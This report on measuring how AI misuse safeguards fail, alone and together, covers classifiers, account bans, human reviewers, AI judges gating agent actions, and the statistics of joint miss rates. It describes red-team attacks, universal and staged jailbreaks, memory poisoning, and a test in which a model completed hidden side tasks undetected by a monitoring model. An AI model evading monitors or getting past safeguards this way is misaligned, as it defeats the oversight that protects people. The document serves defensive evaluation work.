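Refusal training is built into the model's weights, so nobody can switch it off in the released model. A developer tests it by switching off everything else. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 without its live probes or offline monitoring on single prompts, both harmful and harmless, from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to a conversation), the model responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent of the harmful prompts, a miss rate of 5.33 percent, and refused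 none of the harmless ones. With a near-final version of the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product, its miss rate was 0.47 percent and it refused 0.34 percent of the harmless prompts.

So the system prompt is part of this barrier, and a company that builds its own product on the model can't assume it will get the lower miss rate. Some responses may also have been harmless because the model couldn't help with the request, not because of refusal training. Running the same prompts on the helpful-only version would show how many.

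Account bans work over days or weeks, so they have to be tested per account or per whole attempt at misuse. Clymer and colleagues use two tests, because constant bans would leave the main red team less time to look for weaknesses and make its results erratic. In the main test, testers keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds a penalty to their time. A second red team finds out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks that stop banned users from returning. Since testers can't break the law, experts estimate how much time criminals would save with illegal methods.

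A developer can test human reviewers by planting realistic invented cases in their normal queue without telling them which cases are invented. The test should measure how long decisions take as well as whether they are right, because a correct decision that comes after the harm is still a miss. The Forum calls human review inherently slow, although it may be harder to exploit than automated methods.

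Tests of human reviewers are small, so they give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. If reviewers miss two of 40 planted cases, the observed miss rate is 5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 15 percent. Some of the cases should arrive at night and during busy weeks, when reviewers are more likely to make mistakes.

### What zero misses can support

A developer who finds no misses in 300 cases can claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1 percent. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no misses would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9 percent. The result does not show that the miss rate is zero, because even at a true rate of 0.5 percent there would be a 22 percent chance of seeing no misses.

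In general, the upper 95 percent limit is the miss rate p at which

P(x or fewer misses in n cases) = 0.05,

where x is the number of misses the tester found. Statisticians call this the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, limit. With zero misses the equation becomes (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 divided by n. If a tester repeated the whole procedure many times, the limit would fall below the true rate in at most one test in 20.

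| Cases | Misses | Observed miss rate | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 1% | 1.4% |

These are one-sided limits, which suit a safety case because only a high miss rate threatens the argument. Some developers publish two-sided intervals, whose upper end for zero misses in 300 is 1.2 percent. Reviewers should check which kind each figure is before comparing them.

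Anthropic's system card reports a test in which Gray Swan, an outside security firm, ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. The attacker got useful information for none of 100 harmful queries and two of 100 dual-use queries, which have both harmless and harmful uses. If the queries are treated as random samples, the upper limits on the attacker's success rate are about 3 percent for harmful queries and 6 percent for dual-use queries.

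The calculation assumes that the cases are independent draws from the attempts the developer is worried about, but they seldom are. If a tester writes 30 requests and rewords each one ten times, the 300 cases may carry little more information than the original 30, and the limit could be close to 9.5 percent. A developer who wants a separate claim for each of ten categories, with 30 cases in each, also has only 30 cases to support each claim. If there are no misses, the limit is 1 percent for the mixture but 9.5 percent for any one category.

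**Kinds of attack that nobody sampled** are a bigger problem, because the limit doesn't cover them. Suppose 2 percent of real attempts use a kind of attack that is absent from the test set and always beats the classifier. The true miss rate is then at least 2 percent, even if the classifier catches all 3,000 test attacks and the calculated limit is 0.1 percent. Testing another 3,000 attacks of the familiar kinds would lower the limit but not the true miss rate. Once attackers learn which kind works, its share of real attempts will rise.

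### Comparing classifiers at the same false refusal rate

A classifier usually gives each case a score and blocks everything above a threshold. Recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, so a recall of 90 percent means a miss rate of 10 percent. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also blocks more harmless requests.

| Setting | Harmless cases blocked | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
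| Strict | 3% | 98% | 2% |
| Middle | 0.5% | 90% | 10% |
| Lenient | 0.05% | 70% | 30% |

A developer who reports the miss rate from a strict setting and the false refusal rate from a lenient one is describing performance that the classifier doesn't achieve at either setting. To compare two classifiers fairly, the tester sets each to block the same share of harmless cases, say 0.5 percent, and compares their recall. The tester should ideally choose the thresholds on one set of harmless cases and confirm the false refusal rate on another. The same confidence limits apply to false refusals, so showing that their rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 harmless cases with none blocked.

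Precision, the share of blocked cases that were harmful, is less useful for a safety case because it depends on how common harmful cases are. With 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless test cases, the middle setting blocks 900 harmful and 5 harmless ones, a precision above 99 percent. In a million real requests, ten of them harmful, the same classifier blocks nine harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Its precision falls below 0.2 percent, although its miss rate hasn't changed.

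Some developers use two classifiers in sequence to reduce false refusals and compute. Anthropic describes its next-generation classifiers as having a first stage that uses little compute and screens every exchange, then passes only those it flags to a more accurate second stage. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a flag alone doesn't block anything.

The tester has to score that arrangement as one barrier. It misses a harmful case if either stage misses it, so it fails more often than either stage would alone. If the first stage misses 3 percent of harmful cases and the second clears 4 percent of those it receives, the pair misses almost 7 percent. A reviewer who saw the two stages listed as separate barriers and multiplied 3 percent by 4 percent would get 0.12 percent, which is too low by a factor of more than 50.

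### Measuring the effort to defeat a barrier

Clymer and colleagues measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards. This is more informative than a miss rate per request when a person can keep trying all day. Each tester works through the set of harmful requests in any order, which gives a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The estimate also includes the time an attacker would need to replace banned accounts. If a tester needs 40 hours to fulfill most of the set and would have lost six accounts on the way, and each replacement takes five hours, the estimate is 70 hours.

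If every tester fails, the time they spent is only a lower bound on the effort needed. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from that model alone. Given that result, a skilled attacker could need 80 hours or 8,000. The sample size for a claim about attackers' effort is the number of testers, however many prompts they send. If ten testers each fail for 100 hours, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the share of similar people who would succeed in that time is 26 percent.

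Time to defeat seems the better measure against determined attackers, since it shows how much effort an attack takes. Its main weakness is that the second attacker may need much less effort than the first. In an earlier safeguards report, Anthropic said it was most concerned about "universal" jailbreaks, which extract detailed and accurate information for most questions in a domain. If someone publishes one, a barrier that took the red team 200 hours to defeat might take a reader ten minutes. Clymer and colleagues therefore keep the red team working after release and let it search the internet and buy methods on black markets, as a real attacker could.

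### What Anthropic has published about single barriers

Anthropic's 2026 publications contain figures for several individual safeguards. These publications include the system card and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which describes a retrained biology classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) covers a classifier that Anthropic added after one attack technique had led to US export controls.

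| Barrier | Test set | Result | Not measured by this figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, Fable 5.1 | Single prompts in 16 policy areas, no system prompt | 5.33% missed, 0% of harmless prompts refused | Attackers who adapt | Anthropic, September |
| Cyber classifiers, Fable 5.1 | Harmful examples from each blocked category | Practically all flagged | Attackers who adapt, false refusals | Anthropic, September |
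| Added classifier, Fable 5 | One known technique | Over 99% blocked | Other techniques, false refusals | Poireault, July |
| Biology classifier, Fable 5 | Biology queries across Anthropic's products | About 85% fewer switches to a weaker model | Harmful requests missed | Anthropic, August |

The refusal figures come closest to a complete single-barrier result, because they cover both misses and false refusals for the same configuration. But Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts, so readers can't calculate an upper limit for the 0 percent. The 5.33 percent is also an average across very different subjects, and a safety case about pathogens would need the figure for biology. Fable 5.1 did almost two percentage points worse than Claude Opus 5, mostly because of prompts about illegal drugs, and Anthropic says its grading was deliberately strict.

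Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then narrowed the classifier so that it would stop interfering with questions about symptoms and lab results. The company says it verified that the new version would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. But a narrower classifier could miss more of that content, and "generally" could mean 90 percent of the time or 99.9 percent.

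A low overall trigger rate doesn't show that false refusals are rare, either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Fable 5 were active in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That average includes every user who never mentions biology or computer security. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which the safeguards lowered the model's score on graduate-level science questions from 93 percent to 56 percent. People in the affected fields, who are also the most likely to send harmless requests that look dangerous, got a much less useful product than the average suggests.

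Relative improvements are hard to use for a similar reason. Anthropic found that a classifier that reads both sides of a conversation more than halved successful attacks by human testers, but required 50 percent more computing. A risk estimate requires the remaining miss rate, and halving could mean a drop from 20 percent to 10 percent or from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent.

The system card has figures on offline monitoring of the model's own conduct. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 attempt hidden side tasks in a test environment called LinuxArena while another of its models, Claude Opus 4.8, acted as the monitor. Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected in 22 percent of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9 percent with it. If some attempts failed because the model couldn't do the side task, the monitor's miss rate on the successful attempts was higher than these figures. An earlier model, Mythos Preview,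 had reached 15 percent against a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6. Both the attacker and the monitor changed between the two tests, so the figures don't show whether the monitor got better. To find out, Anthropic would have to run both monitors against the same model.

*Towards a Common Standard* finds that today's evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. A developer who wants to credit an identity check or a team of reviewers with a tenfold reduction in risk will usually have to run the test from scratch.

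## Measuring how often barriers fail on the same case

Testing each barrier separately measures its miss rate, but not how often several barriers miss the same case. To measure this overlap, a developer runs every barrier on the same harmful cases and counts how many get past each combination. Choosing cases that make the count meaningful, and collecting enough of them, is harder than the counting.

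### One table for all the barriers

The test record has a row for each case and a column for each barrier, with "caught" or "missed" in every cell. If some barriers check requests and others check answers, each case has to include both, such as a harmful request and a helpful-only model's answer to it.

Suppose a developer runs an input classifier and an output classifier on 1,000 harmful cases.

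| | Output classifier catches | Output classifier misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier catches | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Input classifier misses | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

Individually, the classifiers miss 10 percent and 6 percent of cases. If they failed independently, about six cases would get past both. The table shows 30, so multiplying the two rates would understate the joint miss rate by a factor of five.

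With three or more barriers, the developer should count the cases that all of them missed, because that number can't be worked out from the figures for pairs. Suppose three barriers each miss 10 percent of cases, and any two of them both miss 1 percent, as independence predicts. The share that all three miss could still be anywhere from zero to 1 percent, while multiplying the three miss rates gives 0.1 percent.

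Testers can easily fill in such a table with the wrong cases. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) test seven safeguards around a small open model and warn against combining results from separate attacks. If a tester writes one prompt to beat a filter and another to beat a classifier, both barriers have failed on the same harmful goal, but perhaps no single prompt gets past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version of their study described such results as failures on the same inputs.

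Alotaibi and Ahmed also recommend running the cases with no barrier at all. When they gave all seven safeguards the same 800 attack prompts, two of the safeguards had perfectly correlated failures, and neither had blocked any prompts. They counted a failure whenever the final answer was harmful, and the model answered 73.5 percent of the prompts harmfully with or without those two safeguards. The perfect correlation therefore came from the model's own answers and is not evidence about how the safeguards work.

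Wrong labels can make barriers appear to fail on the same cases. If ten of the 1,000 "harmful" cases are really harmless, good barriers will rightly let all ten through, and the table will show a joint miss rate of at least 1 percent. Before drawing conclusions, someone should read every case that all the barriers missed. There are usually few, and they are the most useful for finding out what the barriers have in common.

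### Turning the counts into a correlation

Statisticians summarize a two-by-two table like the one above with φ (phi), the correlation between two yes-or-no results. It is zero if the barriers miss independently, positive if they miss the same cases more often than chance would produce, and negative if they do so less often. For two barriers with miss rates p₁ and p₂,

joint miss rate = p₁·p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

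The first term is the multiplication rule, and the second corrects for dependence. In the example, φ is 0.34, so the joint miss rate is 0.006 + 0.34 × 0.071, or 3 percent.

This is an identity, so it holds for any two barriers that judge the same cases. Even a weak correlation can greatly increase the joint miss rate when the barriers are good. With φ at 0.1, two barriers that each miss 10 percent of cases miss 1.9 percent together, almost double the 1 percent you get by multiplying their miss rates. Two barriers that each miss 1 percent miss about 0.11 percent together, eleven times the 0.01 percent from multiplication.

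φ is also hard to compare across pairs, because it can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. If p₁ is the smaller rate, the highest possible value is

φ ceiling = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))).

For barriers that miss 1 percent and 20 percent of cases, the maximum possible φ is 0.20. A φ of 0.20 would mean that the weaker barrier misses everything the stronger one misses. Anyone who reports φ for barriers of unequal quality should also report its maximum.

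The conditional miss rate is simpler than φ. It is the share of the cases missed by one barrier that another barrier also misses. In the example, the output classifier misses 6 percent of all cases but 30 percent of those that got past the input classifier. If the two failed independently, both figures would be 6 percent. The joint miss rate is the input classifier's 10 percent miss rate times 30 percent, or 3 percent, and calculating it requires no square roots. Readers without statistical training can check the conditional miss rate, which resembles the beta factor that plant engineers use for shared causes. A safety case should probably give the four counts and the conditional miss rate, and add φ for comparison with published studies.

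### Why separately built barriers fail together

Barriers may not fail independently even if different teams built them from different data, because some cases are harder than others for almost any barrier. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that this variation in difficulty is enough to make separately developed programs fail together, as Yang (2026) recounts in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*.

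Suppose half of the harmful cases are easy and half are hard. Each barrier has a 1 percent chance of missing an easy case and a 19 percent chance of missing a hard one, and the barriers fail independently on any given case. Each barrier's average miss rate is 10 percent, so multiplying the rates for two barriers predicts that both will miss 1 percent of cases. The actual rate is the average of 0.01² and 0.19², which is 1.8 percent. With three barriers, the actual rate is 0.34 percent, more than three times the predicted 0.1 percent.

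The reason is that a case missed by the first barrier has a 95 percent chance of being a hard one, which raises the second barrier's chance of missing it from 10 percent to about 18 percent. In general, the joint miss rate of two such barriers is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across cases. The barriers can miss the same cases this often even if they share no component, dataset or fault, so a dependency table would not reveal the problem.

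A developer can reduce the error by sorting the cases into groups of similar difficulty, multiplying the barriers' miss rates within each group, and then averaging the results. Grouping also gives the joint miss rate on hard cases, which is 3.6 percent in the example. That rate matters because an attacker can choose to send only hard cases.

Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated how much of the overlap in their experiment came from difficulty. They attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests. The average φ between pairs was 0.59, excluding the one strong safeguard, a classifier that blocked nearly everything. The average fell by 71 percent, to 0.17, when they controlled for how often each request succeeded with no safeguard running. On a second model that refuses more readily, difficulty accounted for only 34 percent of the overlap. The share depends so heavily on the model that a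 developer can't rely on a figure from a published study.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The best-known test of independence comes from ordinary software. Engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and accepting the majority's output. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently, using 27 students at two American universities who each wrote the same program.

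Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and determines whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked from the same specification, and their instructors told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared each program's 241 outputs per case with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

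Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent, and eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

Having the students work at separate universities did not prevent shared failures. One program from the University of California at Irvine failed on 97 cases, and a program from the University of Virginia failed on 94 of the same cases, although it failed on only 0.23 percent of cases overall. φ for this pair is only 0.20, but the maximum possible given the two programs' failure rates is 0.21.

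Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these faults. They suggested that some parts of any problem are harder than others, or that testing removes one-off mistakes more readily than common ones. If the second explanation is right, AI classifiers should have the same problem after rounds of patching, because the attacks that still work will tend to be those that everybody finds hard to catch.

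The experiment covered one small program written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson were careful not to generalize from it. However, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus got a similar result with programs written by AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used the same specification with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

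Redundancy still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 cases, while a group of three deciding by majority vote failed on 131. About two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. So correlated barriers can be worth having, as long as the developer credits them with the reduction the tests measured.

### Rules and AI judges on the same agent actions

Yang measured this overlap for safeguards on AI agents. Before an agent deletes a database or sends a file, a gate can check the proposed action and allow it, warn about it, block it or send it to a human for review. Yang ran five gates on 1,119 labeled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One gate was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the action's text. The other four were AI judges, general chat models instructed to assess the action. Three were versions of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus).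 The fourth was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for which Yang used verdicts from an older collection.

The results for two pairs show the main finding. These figures count an action sent for human review as caught.

| Pair | Missed alone | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | −0.02 |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 0.43 |

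Opus missed 59 of the harmful actions. The rules missed seven of those, or 12 percent, which is close to their overall miss rate. Haiku missed 29 of the 59, or 49 percent, almost five times its overall rate. Haiku missed fewer actions overall than the rules did, so someone who looked only at individual scores would have paired it with Opus, and the joint miss rate would have been four times as high as with the rules.

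To compare stacks, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of equivalent independent layers. This is the number of independent layers that would produce the measured joint miss rate if each of them missed the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates. For two layers, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The formula is

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean miss rate).

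For the rules and Opus, the geometric mean of 13.4 and 10.5 percent is 11.9 percent, which gives ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = (−4.38) / (−2.13), or 2.06 layers (95 percent interval 1.72 to 2.48). For Haiku and Opus, the geometric mean is 10.5 percent, which gives ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = (−2.96) / (−2.25), or 1.32 layers (95 percent interval 1.16 to 1.49). So the second AI judge added about a third of an independent layer, while the rules added a full one.

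Other pairs followed the same pattern. With actions sent for review counted as missed, any two judges amounted to between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, while the rules combined with any one judge amounted to between 1.86 and 2.09. All four judges together amounted to 1.65 layers, less than the rules combined with any one judge.

The score can be misleadingly high when the layers' miss rates differ widely. Two layers that miss 1 percent and 20 percent of cases score 1.48 even if they overlap completely, because the geometric mean of their miss rates is much higher than the better layer's miss rate. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible score next to each result. For the rules paired with a judge, that minimum was between 1.01 and 1.09, so unequal miss rates don't explain those pairs' high scores.

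A layer can also score high and still miss many harmful actions. The rules missed 53 percent of the harmful actions in a set from cloud services and related systems, which they were not written for. Even if it fails independently of its partner, a layer with that miss rate lets through about half of the harmful actions its partner misses.

The contrast between rules and judges is clear when Yang pools all three sets of actions, but less certain within each set, where the intervals overlap. The data also favored the rules, because Yang's project had produced all three sets, tuned the rules on one, and added rules after misses on another. On 558 risky command-line scripts from another team, the rules missed 431 and the judges missed between 336 and 407. Pairs that included the rules then scored only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. They were still closer to independence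 than the pairs of judges were, but a developer could not have multiplied their miss rates to estimate how often both would fail.

### Judges from different companies

In Yang's data, AI judges from different companies were little more independent, if at all, than judges from the same company. Pairs of GPT-5.5 and a Claude model scored 1.34 to 1.44 layers, slightly more than the 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models. But GPT-5.5 had judged the actions in larger batches, with no record of its exact instructions or version, which could account for the difference. Yang then added a DeepSeek judge and kept full records. Its pairs with the other four judges scored 1.26 to 1.34, about the same as pairs of Claude models.

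Broader studies of language models have also found shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs.

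Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. They compared 130 models using a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. Difficulty does not seem to explain the trend, because models were only slightly more similar on hard questions than on easy ones. AI judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. This matters when one model checks another's work, because the checker is most lenient toward errors it would make itself.

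Panels of judges lose much of their value as a result. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average φ between their errors was 0.39. Kohli puts the panel at 2.2 independent votes, using a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·average φ),

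where k is the number of judges. At this level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would amount to no more than 2.6 votes. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Kohli's figure describes a panel that averages or votes. Harm gets through a stack of barriers only if all of them miss it, so the figure can't be used as a count of equivalent layers. In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong at once on 5.1 percent of the items, and the geometric mean of their error rates was 32 percent. Yang's formula converts those two rates into 2.6 equivalent layers. Both this number and Kohli's figure are far below nine, but a safety case for a stack should use Yang's measure because it is based on joint misses.

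None of these three studies tested models on detecting dangerous requests, and many of the models are now old, so the studies can't provide a value of φ for today's classifiers. But they do make it unreasonable to assume that two AI judges fail independently just because different companies trained them. The link between capability and shared errors also suggests that newer models could share more errors.

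### A better score that added nothing

A barrier is worth adding if it catches cases the rest of the stack misses, but its score alone is a poor guide to whether it does. Yang took each of the four possible groups of three judges, added another layer and counted the additional harmful actions it stopped. The table gives the total across the four groups, so one action can count more than once. Actions sent for human review count as missed.

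| Added layer | Miss rate alone | Newly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with an extra pack for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth AI judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Simple list of 50 blocked patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

Adding the pack of cloud rules cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth but did not change the miss rate of the whole stack. Almost all of the new catches were cloud actions, and the four judges had already caught every cloud action. A team that reported only the rules' own score could have claimed an improvement, and a reviewer who multiplied miss rates would have wrongly lowered the risk estimate by 20 percent. The list of 50 patterns missed six out of seven harmful actions but still stopped a few that had got past three judges.

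This result comes from one rule pack and fewer than 20 new catches, so it doesn't show that improvements to a barrier are usually redundant. It does suggest that the team maintaining the barrier would do better to work from the cases that the whole stack misses, set some aside for testing, and measure success by how many of them the new version stops.

### How to score an escalation

In the single-barrier tests, when a judge escalated a harmful action to a human, the human's decision would determine whether it was stopped or missed. Yang's study had no human reviewers, so Yang scored every result twice, once counting escalations as caught and once as missed. How escalations were scored mattered most for GPT-5.5, which escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions. The other judges escalated between 2 and 17.

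| Finding | Escalation counts as caught | Escalation counts as missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and the Claude judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Harmful actions it newly stops when added to the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with one Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons on one set of actions in which rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

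Yang's description of these as five conclusions that reverse is a little strong, since GPT-5.5 still has the lowest miss rate of the four judges in the right-hand column, though by a much smaller margin. But the differences are large enough to change which judge a developer would choose. GPT-5.5 looks seven times as accurate as Opus and fairly independent of it when escalations count as caught, but looks like another judge of the same kind when they count as missed.

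The right score depends on what happens after the escalation. If the action runs unless a reviewer objects in time, an unread escalation counts as a miss. If the action waits for approval, the score depends on how often reviewers wrongly approve. If they wrongly approve 5 percent of what they see, GPT-5.5's eight outright misses would rise to about ten, a miss rate of 1.8 percent. The true rate could be higher, because judges are likely to escalate ambiguous actions, which people also get wrong more often. The developer should test reviewers on escalated cases and, until then, report the results under both scoring rules.

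### What it would take to show independence

Yang's study found no significant correlation between rules and judges, but this doesn't show that they fail independently. With only seven joint misses, the true joint miss rate for the rules and Opus could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.6 percent. Multiplying their individual miss rates predicts 1.4 percent, so the data are consistent with independence but also with a joint miss rate nearly twice as high.

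Yang tried to settle this with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any dependence large enough to matter. The test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that the rules miss an action when the judge has missed it, divided by the odds that they miss it when the judge has caught it. If the two fail independently, the ratio is 1. Yang decided in advance to count any ratio between 0.5 and 2 as close enough to independence, but made that decision after seeing results from an older set of judges.

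None of the four rules-and-judge pairs passed. The interval for the rules and GPT-5.5 ran from 0.31 to 10.02. With the data available, three of the pairs could not have passed even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1. All four passed a looser test, which required φ to be below 0.30. Yang rejected that test because GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed it, even though their errors were plainly related, with an odds ratio of 8.5.

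A developer would need much more data to do better. If two barriers each miss 10 percent of harmful cases and are independent, 3,000 harmful cases would produce about 30 joint misses, and the upper 95 percent limit on the joint miss rate would be about 1.4 percent. If each barrier misses only 1 percent, seeing 30 joint misses would take about 300,000 cases. Independence is therefore hardest to show for the best barriers, where a small correlation also increases the joint miss rate by the largest factor.

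A safety case needs only a limit on the joint miss rate, not independence. The developer can calculate this limit from the joint misses alone, as for a single barrier, without any assumption about how the two gates fail. Seven misses in 560 cases give an upper 95 percent limit of about 2.3 percent, which is higher than the 1.4 percent from multiplication but far below the 10.5 percent that Opus missed alone.

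The limit applies only to the barriers as tested, so the record has to show which version produced each verdict. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 throughout, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the substitution was visible only in the log of the model used for each call. It affected 79 percent of the harmful cloud actions but only 32 percent of the harmful actions in the set used to tune the rules, so any difference between the two sets could partly reflect the difference between the models.

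The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test, and Yang's study had no adaptive tester. An attacker who knows the 174 rules can phrase actions so that none of the rules match. The joint miss rate would then equal the judge's own miss rate on those actions.

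## What a test of the whole system shows and hides

A table of verdicts on shared cases, like the one for Yang's agent gates, shows how barriers judge cases written in advance. It leaves out an attacker who studies the assembled stack, and the effects barriers have on each other when they run in sequence. An end-to-end test can include both. It is also the easiest test to explain to a board because it produces a single figure, but even an accurate figure can give a poor idea of how safe the stack is.

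SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* contains a typical end-to-end result. After OpenAI gave a limited group access to the model, SecureBio sent it harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. The product refused 66 percent of the high-risk prompts and answered 99 percent of the safe ones. The best products on the same test refuse more than 90 percent of high-risk prompts, using safeguards inside and around the model. Shared benchmarks like this one let readers compare companies, which is one reason *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends them. But the 66 percent doesn't show whether refusal training or a filter produced most of the refusals, or how many high-risk prompts the product would still refuse if one of them stopped working.

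### One barrier doing all the work

If one barrier stops nearly everything, the end-to-end figure will be low however poor the others are. *MutMem* (2026) reports a test of three layers of defense against false records that an attacker plants in an AI agent's memory. Without the defenses, the system retrieved planted records for 94 of 100 targets. The first layer, a signed label stored with each record, removed every planted record from the results. Adding a detector then made no difference in any of 200 comparisons, and the third layer, which withholds suspicious records, had nothing to withhold. The complete system did very well, but the test provided evidence for only the first layer. The other two might be good backups or useless, and finding out would require testing them without the first.

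Sometimes a layer can't contribute because of how the software connects it to the rest. SafeHarness, a published defense for AI agents, has a stage in which a language model checks suspicious inputs. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) examined its code and found that an input reaches this stage only after it matches a text pattern, and that the match alone is enough to set the warning flag. The language model's verdict therefore can't change the flag, although the stage still rewrites the text that the agent receives.

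Adding a layer can also help. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combined a probe of the main model's internal activity with a separate classifier. The probe picked up signals that the classifier missed, even though the two had the same kind of training data, which would have been a warning sign in a dependency table. The pair worked better than two separate classifiers together.

### A fault that the rest of the system covers

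A barrier can break without visibly changing the end-to-end figure, as happened in BARBICAN, a gateway that screens what passes between a language model and its outside tools. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, whose research group built it, tested it on 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. It blocked 81 percent of the attacks and 4 percent of the harmless prompts. Rules and scoring stages handle the clear cases, a small classifier judges the borderline ones, and the gateway blocks whatever remains unresolved.

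A setting meant for another family of models garbled the text before the classifier read it. Given one attack and one harmless prompt from the borderline group, the classifier scored the attack as more dangerous only 37 percent of the time, worse than chance. Correcting the setting raised this to 79 percent, yet the share of attacks that the whole gateway blocked fell slightly, from 80.67 to 80.34 percent.

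The classifier could hardly affect the outcome. About 97 percent of the 7,453 borderline prompts were attacks, and the gateway blocked all but 152 of the prompts whatever the classifier decided. A verdict of "harmless" could release those 152, but all of them were attacks, so even a perfect classifier would have done no better than one that always answered "attack". A better classifier that answered "harmless" more often could only have let more attacks through.

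In an earlier version of the gateway, a "harmless" verdict could release thousands of harmless prompts. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reran versions from that period and found that introducing the fault raised false refusals from 43 to 65 percent. A later change to another part of the gateway hid the fault without fixing it. If the developers had then relaxed the release rule to block fewer harmless prompts, they would have been relying on a classifier that did worse than chance.

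### When the attacker or the stack changes

An end-to-end figure describes one version of a stack under one set of attacks. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary attacks on a pipeline of safeguards succeeded 0 percent of the time, while a staged attack succeeded 71 percent of the time. The test favored the defense, because the researchers let the pipeline refuse 15 percent of harmless requests, far more than most products could tolerate. The 0 percent figure was correct for ordinary attacks, but a safety case that used it as the miss rate against a determined attacker would have been badly wrong.

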